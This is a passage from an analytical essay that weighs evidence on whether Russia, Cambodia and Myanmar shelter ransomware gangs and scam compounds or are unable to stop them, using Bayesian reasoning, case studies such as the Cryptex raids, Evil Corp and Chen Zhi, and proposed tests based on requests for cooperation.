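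Doubt about any of these conditions weakens the inference more than one might expect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 of every 100 sheltering states would arrest one group and spare the other. If the groups really are alike, only 5 of every 100 incapable states would do the same, because a state too weak to catch one would usually be too weak to catch the other. The contrast is then eight times likelier under sheltering, and it moves an outside government from even odds to 89%. If the groups are not alike, incapable states will show the contrast as often as sheltering ones, since any police force catches easy targets and misses hard ones. An outside government that is 70% sure the groups are alike should therefore expect the contrast from

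$$0.7 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 40 = 15.5$$

of every 100 incapable states. The ratio falls from 8 to about 2.6, and the probability of sheltering to 72%. Even if no incapable state ever treated like groups differently, the ratio could not rise above 3.3. An outside government therefore gains more from checking that two cases are comparable than from finding a more dramatic contrast.

### The Cryptex and UAPS raids

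Russia's best-documented fast response is its action in autumn 2024 against Cryptex, a cryptocurrency exchange, and UAPS, an anonymous payment system. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Coordinated Actions Against Illicit Russian Virtual Currency Exchanges* links both to Sergey Ivanov, a Russian whom it accuses of laundering hundreds of millions of dollars for ransomware gangs and other criminals over about 20 years. On 26 September the United States sanctioned Ivanov and Cryptex, unsealed criminal charges against him and offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. American and Dutch authorities also seized web domains and equipment, working with Operation Endgame, an international police campaign against the services that ransomware gangs depend on.

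Six days later, on 2 October, Russia's Investigative Committee, a federal agency that handles serious crimes, announced its own case. The Moscow Times (2024) reported 148 searches in 14 regions and 96 people detained. Officers also seized 1.5 billion roubles, about $16 million, according to The Record's *Russia arrests nearly 100 with suspected ties to sanctioned crypto exchange*.

Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) argues that nobody could have prepared such a large operation in about a week, so the Russian authorities must have been watching the network for some time. Recorded Future is an American company that sells intelligence on cyber threats and owns The Record. The report's only other evidence for earlier surveillance is a post on a criminal forum by someone who had drawn the same conclusion.

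The argument is still persuasive. Investigators starting from nothing on 26 September would have had to identify the suspects, find their addresses and organise officers across 14 regions. The Committee's figures also suggest that work began earlier. When it announced the case, it put the services' turnover for 2023 at 112 billion roubles, about $1.2 billion, and the suspects' unlawful income at 3.7 billion roubles. Even if the raids turned up accounts, adding up a year of a secret payment system's business would normally take more than a few days.

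Earlier surveillance would show that Russia had the knowledge and skill to act, but not why it had waited. Recorded Future thinks the authorities held the case back until foreign pressure made it useful. But an honest police force might have acted at the same moment. Once the Americans and the Dutch had seized the domains, the suspects knew that someone was after them, and investigators still building a case would have had to act before the suspects fled or destroyed their records. To choose between these explanations, an outside government would need to know when the surveillance began and whether anyone had blocked earlier arrests.

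The case also continued after foreign attention had moved on. CNews' *Отсидевший за госизмену бывший сотрудник Центра информационной безопасности ФСБ пожаловался на конфискацию* (2026) reports that investigators identified Dmitry Dokuchaev, a former FSB major, as the payment system's largest user and searched his property in 2025. In April 2026 a court confiscated assets from him and his relatives, including five flats and five foreign cars. Dokuchaev had already served a sentence for treason and had probably lost any protection he once had. Even so, a case meant only to impress Washington in October 2024 is unlikely to have led to confiscations 18 months later.

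Russia may also have had its own reasons for closing the network. The U.S. Treasury traced $51.2 million in ransomware proceeds to Cryptex, and $720 million in transactions with services that ransomware gangs and other cybercriminals often used. The $51.2 million covers more than a decade, according to The Record, while the Russian figure of $1.2 billion in turnover covers a single year. The two are not directly comparable, since the $51.2 million is for Cryptex alone, but ransomware was probably a small part of the business. Any government would object to a secret bank of that size, and the likely charges included unlawful banking.

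### The Trickbot and Conti leaders

Trickbot is a criminal group whose members developed the Conti ransomware. In May 2024 Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, put one member, Fyodor Andreev, on its most-wanted list, and Russian media reported his arrest that July. In 2025 the BKA announced that four more members were on the European Union's most-wanted list. One was Vitaly Kovalev, whom German authorities describe as Conti's leader. By October 2025, Recorded Future had seen no action by Russian police against any of the four.

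| Condition | Cryptex and UAPS | The four Trickbot members |
|---|---|---|
| Similar difficulty | Cash and property in Russia, and possible offences against Russian banking law | Victims and much of the evidence abroad |
| Same agencies | The Investigative Committee led the case | Unclear, with alleged links to the FSB and other intelligence services |
| Similar knowledge | The United States had publicly named Ivanov | Germany had publicly named all four |

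The knowledge condition holds well, since the Russian police had the men's names. The difficulty condition holds only in part, because prosecutors need foreign evidence to prove a ransomware attack on a foreign company, as the REvil case showed, but Russian records may be enough to prove unlawful banking. The need for foreign evidence could explain why nobody has put Kovalev on trial. It does not explain why the police, if he is in Russia, have not visibly questioned him or searched his home.

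Russian police could also have started with the money. In August 2026 a Moscow court convicted three former police officers of stealing from customers of Garantex, another Russian cryptocurrency exchange on the American sanctions list. *Оперативники и следователь приговорены к лишению свободы за хищение крипты* (Akinina, 2026) reports that the officers sent the exchange a request about two people's wallets in 2022, opened a sham theft case and forged a court order to freeze the owners' accounts. They then moved about 6.2 million roubles to an accomplice. If police could freeze accounts at Garantex with a forged court order, they could presumably freeze a ransomware gang's account there with a real one.

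Russia does not publicise everything it does, so the contrast with Cryptex is less sharp than it looks. Leaked chats among gang members mention Conti members whom the police detained and soon released, and Recorded Future says that many of these cases went unreported in both Russian and English-language media. The company interprets the short detentions as gestures to satisfy foreign governments, but they might also have been failed investigations or attempts by officers to get bribes. Andreev's arrest also makes it harder to argue that the whole group was untouchable.

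The evidence for the group's ties to the state varies in quality. In the leaked chats, a senior member called "Professor" gives a list to Russian military intelligence, the GRU, and says that contacts in the foreign intelligence service, the SVR, want information about COVID-19. Gang members may exaggerate such connections to impress one another. Another hacker claims in the chats that "Bentley" has links to the FSB. Recorded Future takes "Bentley" to be Kovalev, but its own list also gives the name as an alias of Maksim Galochkin, another of the four. A claim that a member of parliament protected Conti rests on one unnamed researcher's account of shared flights to Dubai.

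Government statements give firmer support in Kovalev's case. When Britain and the United States imposed sanctions on him in 2023, they said he had a relationship with the Russian intelligence services, according to The Record. That is still an allegation, but it does not depend on who "Bentley" was.

### Evil Corp

The most detailed official account of protection concerns Evil Corp, a gang that stole more than $100 million from banks and other companies. In December 2019 the United States indicted and sanctioned its leader, Maksim Yakubets. The Treasury said he was working for the FSB as of 2017 and by April 2018 was applying for a licence to handle classified Russian information. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant* (2021) quotes the statement.

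On 1 October 2024, the day before Russia announced the Cryptex raids, Britain, the United States and Australia imposed further sanctions on Evil Corp. Britain's National Crime Agency said that Russian intelligence services had directed the group to carry out cyberattacks and espionage against NATO allies before 2019. According to the agency's paper, which The Insider quotes, Yakubets became the group's main contact with Russian officials, and his father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, was key to its ties to the state. The agency alleges that Benderskiy, once a senior official in a secretive FSB unit, used his FSB connections after the 2019 sanctions to protect the hackers from the Russian authorities (Stars and Stripes, 2024).

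If that is true, it is much better evidence of sheltering than an absence of arrests. Benderskiy's efforts imply that he, at least, thought the authorities could act, since nobody needs protection from police who cannot. The difference in timing is also some evidence. Russian investigators raided the Cryptex network six days after the American announcement, whereas nearly five years had passed since the United States named Yakubets.

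The British and American findings are intelligence assessments by governments hostile to Russia, and no court has tested them. The two countries also cooperate closely, so their agreement should not count as independent confirmation. The findings may not apply to other gangs either. Computer Weekly reports that the British agency called Evil Corp's relationship with the state highly unusual, and said that most Russian gangs work for money and enjoy only some protection, at arm's length.

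### From tolerance to management

*Dark Covenant 3.0* makes the broader claim that since 2023 the Russian government has moved from passively tolerating cybercriminals to actively managing them. According to the report, the government sacrifices those who are of little use to it, such as money launderers, and protects those who supply intelligence. The first report in the series, published in 2021, sorted the links between hackers and the state into direct ties, such as recruitment by the FSB, indirect ties, in which the state appears to use criminals' tools or people, and tacit agreement, in which officials ignore crimes because they suit the state.

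The 2025 report covers May 2024 to September 2025 and draws on police announcements, Russian court and media reports, leaked chats, and messages on criminal forums and Telegram. Recorded Future says it treats all such events as "indicators, not dispositive proof" of what the Russian state wants. Its conclusions are less cautious than its method, as it predicts with "high confidence" that Russia will keep sacrificing the launderers and protecting the more useful hackers.

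The evidence for a change since 2023 is weak. The timeline of Russian police action in Recorded Future's report lists eight events between July 2024 and June 2025, and the company directly connects only two of them, the Cryptex raids and Andreev's arrest, with Operation Endgame. There is no comparable count for earlier years, so the timeline cannot show an increase. Earlier evidence also contradicts the idea that Russia used to be passive. If the British account of Evil Corp is right, Russian intelligence services were already giving hackers assignments before 2019, and Recorded Future's 2021 report describes the FSB recruiting hackers under threat of prosecution.

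The theory is also hard to disprove. When Russia arrests nobody, Recorded Future sees protection. When police detain someone briefly, it sees a show for foreigners, and when they detain nearly 100 people, it sees the state sacrificing people it no longer needs. Because the theory fits all of these outcomes, none of them is evidence for it. Recorded Future also says that members of REvil received suspended sentences, although all eight who were tried got prison terms. The mistake makes the courts look more lenient than they were.

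Its narrower claim, that Russia enforces the law selectively, has better support. The U.S. Treasury also says that Russia offers cybercriminals a safe harbour, and the Evil Corp findings describe how one group obtained protection. But a selective policy need not be new or centrally managed.

### The rule against attacking Russians

Russian-speaking ransomware gangs commonly forbid attacks on Russia and other members of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics. Some build the rule into their software. Justin Sherman, in DFRLab's *Take the Bribe but Watch Your Back*, writes that REvil changed its code to avoid computers that use Russian and that most Russian malware does something similar. He describes an unspoken bargain in which hackers focus on foreign targets, avoid undermining the Kremlin's aims and help the state when it asks.

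The gangs' rule against robbing Russians is useful evidence because they give up money to follow it. They presumably expect Russian police to find them if they break it, and they know better than foreign analysts how easily the police could do so. The case of Lurk, a gang that mainly attacked victims inside Russia, suggests they are right. Police arrested its leader in 2016, and Russia imprisoned 21 of its members in 2022.

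The rule against attacking Russian targets is strong evidence that Russia can identify hackers, but weaker evidence that it could convict the same people for attacks abroad. A Russian bank that loses money can give its records to the police the same day, whereas an American hospital's records may never reach them. A gang could therefore avoid Russian targets because the Russian police are competent, without any bargain with the Kremlin.

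Since May 2024, Recorded Future has also seen ransomware operators forbid attacks on the BRICS countries, which include China, India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. The company thinks the gangs want to avoid embarrassing Moscow in front of its partner countries. Fear of the Russian police alone is a weaker explanation for this ban, since the police can't help a victim in Brazil any more easily than one in Canada. But gang members who travel to Dubai would also have good reason to avoid provoking the police there.

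### Bribes, rivalries and control of the services

Parts of the Russian state have had real weaknesses. Sergei Mikhailov, who was deputy head of the FSB's cyber centre in the early 2010s and was later jailed in Russia for treason, told a Recorded Future source that the FSB did not have enough technical experts. The shortage also gave it a reason to recruit criminals. Milan Patel, a former chief technology officer of the FBI's cyber division, said that when the Americans told the Russians whom they were looking for, the suspect would disappear and later turn up working for the Russian government. If Patel is right, the FSB could find suspects once it had their names, and its lack of staff led it to shelter them.

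Bribery is another possible reason for inaction. In February 2022 the interior ministry's computer crime department arrested six hackers in Perm who sold stolen payment card data. Investigators then learned that the men had been paying Grigory Tsaregorodtsev, an FSB counterintelligence officer, who had discovered their business in 2016 and approached them for money. In April 2024 a court sentenced him to nine years in prison for taking a bribe of $1.7 million, fined him 320 million roubles and stripped him of his rank. His lawyers argued that he was guilty only of fraud, because he had never provided the protection they paid for.

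For about six years, an FSB officer knew about the hackers and let them carry on. The state had the knowledge and skill to stop them, since another agency eventually did. But nothing in the case suggests that anyone in Moscow had approved the arrangement. An outside government that saw only the six years of inaction might have concluded that the Kremlin was sheltering the gang, when in fact one officer was enriching himself.

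Sherman reads the sentence differently, suggesting that the FSB abandoned Tsaregorodtsev because his failure to protect his clients made the service's other promises of protection look worthless. He offers no direct evidence and admits that it is very difficult to know what happened. A simpler explanation is that the interior ministry had caught an FSB officer taking bribes and the FSB did not think him worth defending. It is also unclear why the police went after the hackers, since their victims were American. One possible reason is that the US government had contacted Russian police about the scheme. Another is that many of the hackers' customers were reportedly Russians hiding purchases from financial regulators. If the second reason mattered, the Perm case resembles Cryptex, because both businesses helped people escape Russia's own financial controls.

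Rivalry between agencies is a more serious problem for the comparison between Cryptex and Conti. Some Conti members believed the intelligence services were neutral or sympathetic towards ransomware, while the police sided with the Americans. If they were right, the Investigative Committee may have been free to raid a payment system but not to act against a hacker who worked with the FSB.

But the rivalry is not absolute, as the FSB itself carried out the REvil raids. The agencies can also work together when Russia is the victim. TASS carried an FSB statement that the service, the interior ministry and the Investigative Committee had together detained more than 200 people in 43 regions for running SIM boxes, devices that route calls through many phone cards. The FSB said Ukrainian intelligence was using the boxes to recruit saboteurs. The figures are the FSB's own, and SIM boxes are easier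 to find than a careful programmer, but the campaign shows that having separate agencies is not a great obstacle when the leadership cares about the result.

That leaves the possibility that the leadership cannot discipline its own services. It has punished individual officers. Besides Mikhailov, Russia jailed Dokuchaev, his colleague at the cyber centre, who received six years after admitting guilt. In a case unrelated to ransomware, Meduza (2026) reports an 11-year sentence for an FSB officer who extorted money from a technology company. These convictions show that an FSB post does not guarantee immunity, but they are little help in judging how many corrupt officers remain. Tsaregorodtsev might still be taking money if a rival agency had not arrested his clients.

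Weak control is therefore a believable explanation for a small gang that pays a provincial officer, since nobody in Moscow may know about it, but it is much less convincing for Evil Corp. In 2019 the United States publicly accused Yakubets of working for the FSB, so Russia's leaders could hardly have missed the allegation. Benderskiy may have had friends too powerful to cross, but a state that had just jailed the deputy head of the FSB's cyber centre could probably have questioned Yakubets, his son-in-law.

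## Scam compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar, where weakness is more plausible

A hacker in Russia can work from any flat with an internet connection, so the police can at least claim not to know where he is. Southeast Asia's online fraud industry is much easier to find. Much of it operates from scam compounds, guarded buildings where up to several thousand people persuade strangers abroad to send money, often through invented romances or investments. The US government estimates that Americans lost $10 billion to the region's scam centres in 2024, according to Reuters' *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026).

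Many of the workers are prisoners. For *I Was Someone Else's Property* (2025), Amnesty International interviewed 58 people who had been held in Cambodian compounds and concluded that traffickers had brought in all but one of them, usually with a false job offer. The compounds had walls or fences, usually topped with barbed or razor wire, and guards who beat people for trying to leave.

A walled compound cannot move overnight, though its workers can, and it needs steady electricity and internet. Amnesty International's researchers had no police powers, yet they identified 53 compounds in Cambodia and visited all but one. A government can therefore hardly claim not to know where the compounds are. It can still say that it lacks officers, honest police or control of the district, and there is some truth in this in both Cambodia and Myanmar.

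### Cambodia's limited means

The best evidence of incapacity in Cambodia comes from Kampot, a province on the Vietnamese border. In February 2026 officials there showed reporters My Casino, a complex with rows of computer stations and a fake Indian police station. The workers had fled after the authorities detained its alleged boss, Ly Kuong. In Business Today's *Cambodia seals 190 alleged scam centres in sweeping crackdown on fraud networks* (2026), the provincial police chief says his force of about 1,000 police and 300 military police could not have stopped the 6,000 to 7,000 people who left.

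His arithmetic is reasonable, but the police did not need to hold 7,000 people, many of whom may have been victims, to close the site. One arrest had apparently emptied it. The state could easily detain an owner, and the police could have done so earlier.

Cambodia's anti-trafficking committee told Amnesty International in a May 2025 letter that the authorities had received 3,553 requests for help from foreigners since the beginning of 2024. It said they had found the people in 1,762 cases and failed to find them in 335. The other 1,456 requests lacked a name, an address or a way to reply. This difficulty is believable, since captives may not know where they are.

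But the committee also wrote that such information "is not considered as formal complaint that necessitates a criminal investigation". The police could therefore find a captive without investigating his captors. Amnesty International found that in many rescues the police did not enter the compound. A manager met them at the gate and handed over the person who had asked for help. A small patrol facing dozens of guards might accept this out of weakness, but it could have come back with more officers.

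Amnesty International concluded that the Cambodian state had acquiesced in the abuse and might be complicit. According to Asia Sentinel's *Under Pressure, Cambodia Cleans Out Cyberscam Compounds*, the US State Department's 2025 trafficking report described senior officials and business leaders as reportedly involved in and profiting from the scams. Cambodia has long denied that its senior officials are complicit.

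In July 2025 Prime Minister Hun Manet ordered a national crackdown and warned officials that they could lose their posts if they did not cooperate. The official totals for the crackdown have since grown greatly. Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026) gives the latest count, and Báo Gia Lai's *Campuchia triệt phá 86 ổ lừa đảo trực tuyến* (2026) gives an earlier one in more detail. Amnesty International's *Falling Through the Cracks* (2026) includes several others.

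| Date | Official total | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 to early 2025 | 28 locations | Amnesty International |
| Late July 2025 | Nearly 140 raided | Amnesty International |
| December 2025 | 118 raided | Amnesty International |
| February 2026 | About 190 sealed off | Business Today |
| March 2026 | 236 shut down | Amnesty International |
| End of August 2026 | 663 raided, 86 large centres closed | Báo Gia Lai |
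| End of October 2026 | 972 raided | Xinhua |

The totals are hard to reconcile. The running total of raids fell between July and December 2025, even though a running total cannot fall. Officials reported 5,778 people charged and detained by the end of September 2026, but only 5,032 by the end of October. The definitions may have changed, and a "location" may now be a rented flat.

Even so, if the figures are roughly right, Cambodia went from acting against 28 locations in over a year to more than 100 within months, far too quickly to have trained a new police force. In that case, the main change was in the government's priorities, and much of the earlier weakness was a choice. If the figures are badly inflated, the state may be as weak as it says, but its government is exaggerating its efforts.

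Amnesty International's count is much lower. By the end of April 2026 it had confirmed 86 compounds and found evidence at only 24 of them that the authorities had entered during the crackdown. It acknowledges the police probably raided others without its knowledge. The minister in charge, Chhay Sinarith, called the findings "selective, one-sided", and said the gangs were organized to evade the police.

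By late August the government claimed that Cambodia had no compounds left, according to the Associated Press' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026). It says it has closed 86 large centres, the same number as Amnesty International's total. The government has not published a full list of the sites it raided, according to CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026), so nobody outside it can check whether they are the same places.

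Officials now say the gangs have moved into rented houses, guesthouses, cafés and even vehicles. A claim that the police cannot find the scammers is much easier to believe for these places than it was for a walled compound with a guard tower.

### Chen Zhi and the Chinese request

The most revealing case is Chen Zhi, the Chinese-born chairman of Prince Group, one of Cambodia's largest conglomerates. He became a Cambodian citizen and, according to DW, advised Hun Manet and his father, the former prime minister Hun Sen. Asia Sentinel reports that he donated more than $18 million to the government.

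In October 2025 the United States charged Chen with fraud and money laundering, alleging that he ran compounds that used forced labour. American officials announced that they had seized $15 billion in bitcoin, and the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on his businesses. Singapore had been investigating him since 2024. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Police arrest three Singaporeans in money laundering investigation* (2026), its officers seized or froze more than S$150 million in assets in October 2025, but could not arrest Chen because he was not in Singapore.

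Cambodia at first reacted defensively to the sanctions, but on 6 January 2026 it arrested Chen and two other men and sent them to China. *Founder and Chairman of Prince Group Arrested* (2026), from the Cambodian state news agency AKP, quotes the interior ministry as saying that it acted "pursuant to a request" from the Chinese authorities. Two days after the arrest, the central bank put Prince Bank into liquidation. In April, again at Beijing's request, Cambodia sent Li Xiong to China, where state television called him a core member of Chen's gang.

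The government could easily find the chairman of a company headquartered in Phnom Penh. His citizenship might have legally prevented the government from handing him over, but the government revoked it.

The arrest came 12 weeks after the American charges and formally answered a Chinese request. Western pressure may still have had an effect, since the sanctions had made Chen a much less useful friend. Reuters' *Cambodia arrests, extradites alleged scam tycoon Chen Zhi to China* (2026) reports that the arrest ended a joint investigation with China lasting several months. That investigation may have started before the charges. China may have wanted to keep Chen out of an American court, though this is a guess, and it is unclear whether Washington formally asked Cambodia for him.

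A weak state might also cooperate more with some governments than with others. A police force with few financial investigators will do best with a partner that sends its own officers and brings a finished case, as China may have done here. Unequal cooperation suggests sheltering only if the government that received less of it offered comparable help and evidence.

Cambodia has also responded to other governments when they had leverage over it. Amnesty International found that police had long known about scams on Bokor mountain but acted there only after the widely publicised death of a South Korean man. Thailand made the removal of compounds part of two ceasefire agreements after border fighting in 2025. The pattern suggests that the state chose which cases to take up in response to pressure, whoever applied it.

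### Myanmar's border with Thailand

Myanmar's government can more plausibly claim that it is unable to act, because it does not fully control the land where the country's best-known scam compounds stand. KK Park and Shwe Kokko are in Myawaddy, a township across the Moei River from the Thai town of Mae Sot. Armed groups from the Karen ethnic minority hold much of the area.

The most important of these groups is the Karen National Army (KNA), formerly called the Karen Border Guard Force. Yatai, a company registered in Hong Kong, set up Shwe Kokko with the KNA's predecessor in 2017, according to research cited in OpIndia's *Myanmar military blows up online scam centres in Myawaddy* (2025). Yatai denies involvement in crime. A Reuters photo caption in Interaksyon's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centers still operating despite crackdowns* (2026) also links the Border Guard Force to running KK Park.

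Thailand could hurt the compounds without Myanmar's help because they relied on Thai power and internet connections. It cut both in February 2025. Thai Examiner's *Mae Sot Police raid and smash internet transmission facilities* (2026) calls this a critical blow, but the operators found substitutes. The Nation's *Cyber police, NBTC cut cross-border internet links in Tak raids* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Thai police found fibre-optic cables running under the river, and others leading from an abandoned warehouse towards Shwe Kokko. Less than three weeks later, they raided three more buildings that were beaming signals across the border. Troops in Myanmar had meanwhile seized 101 satellite internet routers in Shwe Kokko.

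Myanmar's army moved against both sites in the autumn of 2025. The army said that by 23 November it had demolished 217 of the 635 buildings it had identified in KK Park. It detained 1,746 foreigners in Shwe Kokko over six days. The demolitions later stopped for almost two months and resumed in May 2026, after the army's leader, Min Aung Hlaing, became president.

According to a Thai news report carried by Headtopics (2026), the army then worked alongside the KNA, and the local Karen forces did not resist. Some scammers had already moved deeper into Myanmar. Others were reportedly trying to set up farther along the Thai border, guarded by KNA soldiers. If so, the militia was helping to demolish old compounds while protecting new ones.

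The army could clearly bring excavators and explosives into these places, but perhaps only because the KNA agreed, possibly after the valuable people and equipment had gone. Arresting the militia's leaders would be a much harder test, since it could turn an armed partner into an enemy during a civil war. The KNA has an obvious stake in the compounds, but none of this establishes whether the generals in the capital take a share.

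An army that leaves a border to a militia in a sense chooses to be unable to act there, although an army fighting on several fronts may have little choice. An outside government would therefore do better to ask what the generals have done to restrain the KNA than to count demolished buildings. *Myanmar Military Takes Down Chinese Scam Call Center* (Chaiyaporn, 2026) reports that the gangs were still retreating into remote border areas in October 2026.

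### Warnings before raids

Amnesty International's 2026 report describes at least four occasions on which Cambodian compound managers moved people out before a raid, probably after a warning from the police. One was at a compound in Chrey Thum that the authorities had first investigated in August 2022. In early 2026 its managers told Winta, a captive East African woman, and others that the police were coming, then drove them across the country to another compound near Poipet. A second survivor said a car with military number plates had led them there.

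Mech and Keeton-Olsen report in *Raids across Phnom Penh and Surrounding Areas Disperse Scam Workers* that residents in and around Phnom Penh also saw workers leave before the police came. In The Star's *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown* (2026), Julia Dickson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington calls most of the crackdown "quite performative". She thinks key people may be getting warnings before the raids.

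Even if the government sincerely wanted to catch the managers, a single bribed officer could warn them by telephone. Some managers may not have needed an informant, because the government had publicly promised to eliminate the scams by April 2026 and a convoy of several hundred police is easy to see. Managers also have a reason to exaggerate their links to the police, since captives who believe those links exist are less likely to call for help.

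If the survivor is right about the military plates, they are harder to explain as guesswork, because a manager can guess that a raid is coming but someone has to provide him with an escort. Even then, the car might show only that one officer took bribes.

The government's response to a leak is better evidence. A government with disloyal police can tell fewer people about the next raid, bring in officers from another province and investigate those who knew about the last one. By the end of August 2026 Cambodia had dealt with four cases involving 15 officials and officers suspected of helping the scammers, which is very few for a campaign of hundreds of raids.

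### Reopening after raids

Abuse continued at 20 of the 53 compounds in Amnesty International's 2025 report after the police or army intervened. Only two of the 53 appeared to have closed because of an intervention. The police had visited nine of the 20 more than once. At one compound outside Phnom Penh, police reportedly detained more than 1,000 foreigners in October 2024. A few months later, managers there tortured an 18-year-old Thai woman who had tried to escape.

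Weak states have trouble keeping places closed. A raid takes a day, but guarding an empty building takes officers every day for months, and the gangs can wait. Thai police were still finding and cutting new cable links a year after the official cut-off, so a problem's persistence alone does not show that a government is sheltering anyone.

Where scammers reappear helps show whether the state is unable to stop them or is sheltering them. Stephanie Baroud, an Interpol analyst, told the Miami Herald (2026) that Cambodia's centres were splintering and "popping up in other places", as one would expect if the police were doing their job but could not keep up. A centre reopening in the same building is much stronger evidence of sheltering, because the police know the address and can find out who owns it.

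Keeping a building closed can also take few resources. In February 2026 the authorities turned an abandoned compound, Mango 2, into an immigration detention centre. They could also cut off the electricity to other closed compounds or inspect them every week, and in March the interior ministry said it was re-inspecting closed sites. If compounds reopen despite such checks, a shortage of staff is a poor excuse.

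In 2019 Hun Sen announced a ban on online gambling, apparently under pressure from Beijing, and by 2020 an estimated 450,000 Chinese people had left Cambodia. The state had driven the industry out with little more than an announcement, but within a few years the country again had large compounds run by Chinese gangs.

### Workers arrested and owners left alone

By December 2025 Cambodia had arrested 4,983 suspects in the crackdown. It described 168 of them, about 3%, as ringleaders or accomplices. Most of the others were foreigners, and it deported 4,039 people. None of the 73 survivors whom Amnesty International interviewed for its 2026 report had been officially recognized as a trafficking victim.

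An honest but overstretched police force would also arrest mostly workers. They are in the building when the police arrive, while the owner may be abroad and hold the property through several companies. Proving the owner's guilt requires tracing money, which few police forces do well. As with the Russian cases, the comparison is useful only between people who are about equally easy to catch.

Casinos are a fairer test, because their owners must identify themselves to the government to get a licence. In December 2025 and January 2026, during the crackdown, the gambling commission approved plans for at least 16 casinos that Amnesty International links directly to known compounds. Amnesty's analysis of the licensing papers for 12 of the sites found that casino owners controlled the buildings where the abuse had taken place.

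This is stronger evidence than a failure to arrest someone, because the state approved these businesses when refusing would have required no resources. Incapacity could still explain the approvals if the licensing office never consulted the police. But in July 2025 Hun Manet had ordered the same commission to protect casinos against scams, torture and trafficking. By the end of October 2026 the authorities had revoked 18 casino licences and suspended ten, so they have partly corrected the problem.

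The arrests of Chen and Ly Kuong also show that wealthy men can now be arrested. But both arrests came late, and Ly Kuong's followed a BBC investigation linking him to several compounds. In September 2026, more than a year into the campaign, Cambodia was still announcing that it would now go after the "masterminds".

One corrupt police chief may be responsible for all the tip-offs, reopened compounds and protected owners in a province. Suppose each of these signs is three times as likely if the state is sheltering the compounds as if it is unable to close them. An outside government that starts at even odds should then put the probability of sheltering at 96% after three independent signs, but at only 75% if all three have a single cause. The casino approvals came from a different agency in the capital, so they add more to the case for sheltering than another report of a tip-off would.

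## Requests and offers of help as tests

An outside government can ask the host state to do something, or offer to do it for the state, and see how the state responds. It can do this without waiting for tip-offs and reopened buildings to come to light. The 2016 sanctions model by Bapat and colleagues does not include such requests and offers.

A state that cannot close a scam compound or find a hacker should welcome foreign specialists who can. If it is sheltering the offenders, it has reason to refuse, because the specialists would end an activity it finds useful and might discover who had been protecting the offenders.

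Accepting help has drawbacks even for an honest government. Foreign officers will see its files and learn how its police work, and its citizens will see that it needed outside help. Refusing also brings a penalty, such as sanctions or public blame. An incapable state will accept if the harm from letting outsiders in is smaller than the combined benefit of ending the activity and avoiding the penalty. A sheltering state will refuse if accepting would harm it more than the penalty would. The offer separates the two kinds of state only if both conditions hold.

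The payoffs in this table are invented. An incapable state gains 10 if the activity ends, and any state that refuses loses 3 as a penalty.

| Case | Host state | If it accepts | If it refuses | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test works | Incapable; letting outsiders in costs it 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 | −3 | Accepts |
| The test works | Sheltering | −8 | −3 | Refuses |
| The test fails | Incapable; letting outsiders in costs it 15 | 10 − 15 = −5 | −3 | Refuses |
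| The test fails | Sheltering | −8 | −3 | Refuses |

When the test fails, the outside government could make a less intrusive offer, which would reduce the loss of 15. It could also raise the penalty to 6. The frightened but incapable state would then accept, since it would lose 5 instead of 6, while the sheltering state would still refuse, since accepting would mean losing 8. With a penalty of 9, both would accept. The outside government would not know which kind of state it was dealing with, but this would hardly matter if the specialists could finish the job.

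In practice nobody knows these numbers, and they are not independent. A threat that increases the harm a state expects from refusing may also make the outsiders look more dangerous, which makes letting them in seem riskier.

Signalling theory explains why a promise to cooperate is weak evidence. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, study a state that wants to convince a challenger that it would fight over a disputed object. Its word is not enough, because a state that would back down has the same reason to say it would fight. An expensive step such as a military exercise convinces the challenger only if copying it would not be worthwhile for a state that would back down. Likewise, any government can promise full cooperation, but opening a server room to foreign investigators harms a sheltering state much more than an innocent one.

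Sawada and colleagues propose a less demanding method. Before a state knows how strongly it will feel about a future dispute, it binds itself, perhaps by law or through an automated system, to a rule that links its resolve to a visible action. The action then only has to be recognisable. A host state could adapt this by passing a law that obliges its agencies to request foreign help whenever they cannot stop a serious cross-border attack within a day. This would go further than norm 13(c), under which such a state "may consider" asking. But the state would have to pass the law before it had anything to hide, and its agencies would have to obey it afterwards.

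### A graded series of requests

The offers that separate best are also the most intrusive, so it makes sense to begin with requests that almost any state could meet.

| Request | What the host state needs | An innocent reason for failing |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the notice | Someone who reads the messages | It went to the wrong office |
| Preserve records | An order to a company not to delete data | No legal power to give the order |
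| Name an official in charge | A minister's decision | Agencies are fighting over the case |
| Cut one service | Control of one power line, internet link or bank account | A hospital uses the same line |
| Admit advisers | Willingness to let foreigners see how its police work | Fear of spying |
| Consent to outside action | Willingness to let foreigners act on its territory or networks | Fear of losing authority |

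A state may be too weak to dismantle a gang of 200 people, but general weakness cannot explain leaving a message unanswered for a week. A useful request specifies one action, a deadline, and a result that outsiders can check. "Do more about cybercrime" is too vague to serve as a test. An outside government that asks for a particular server to be disconnected by noon on Friday can check from its own computers whether the server is still running.

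A narrow request also forces the host state to make a narrow excuse. If the host state says it cannot trace a payment because it has no financial investigators, the outside government can offer to send some. The excuse may well be true. Byman (2005), in *Confronting Passive Sponsors of Terrorism*, notes that few governments, particularly in the developing world, have people who can trace money, and recommends training them. But a government that turns down the investigators can no longer give the lack of them as its excuse, though it may have another reason for keeping foreigners out of its banks.

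Agreement and refusal carry different weight at each step. A sheltering state can easily acknowledge an email, so an acknowledgement proves little, and many honest governments would refuse to let foreign police operate on their territory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 of every 100 incapable states and 80 of every 100 sheltering ones would acknowledge a notice, while 50 incapable states and 5 sheltering ones would consent to outside action. For an outside government that starts at even odds, the probability of sheltering would become:

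| Request | If the state agrees | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the notice | 46% | 80% |
| Consent to outside action | 9% | 66% |

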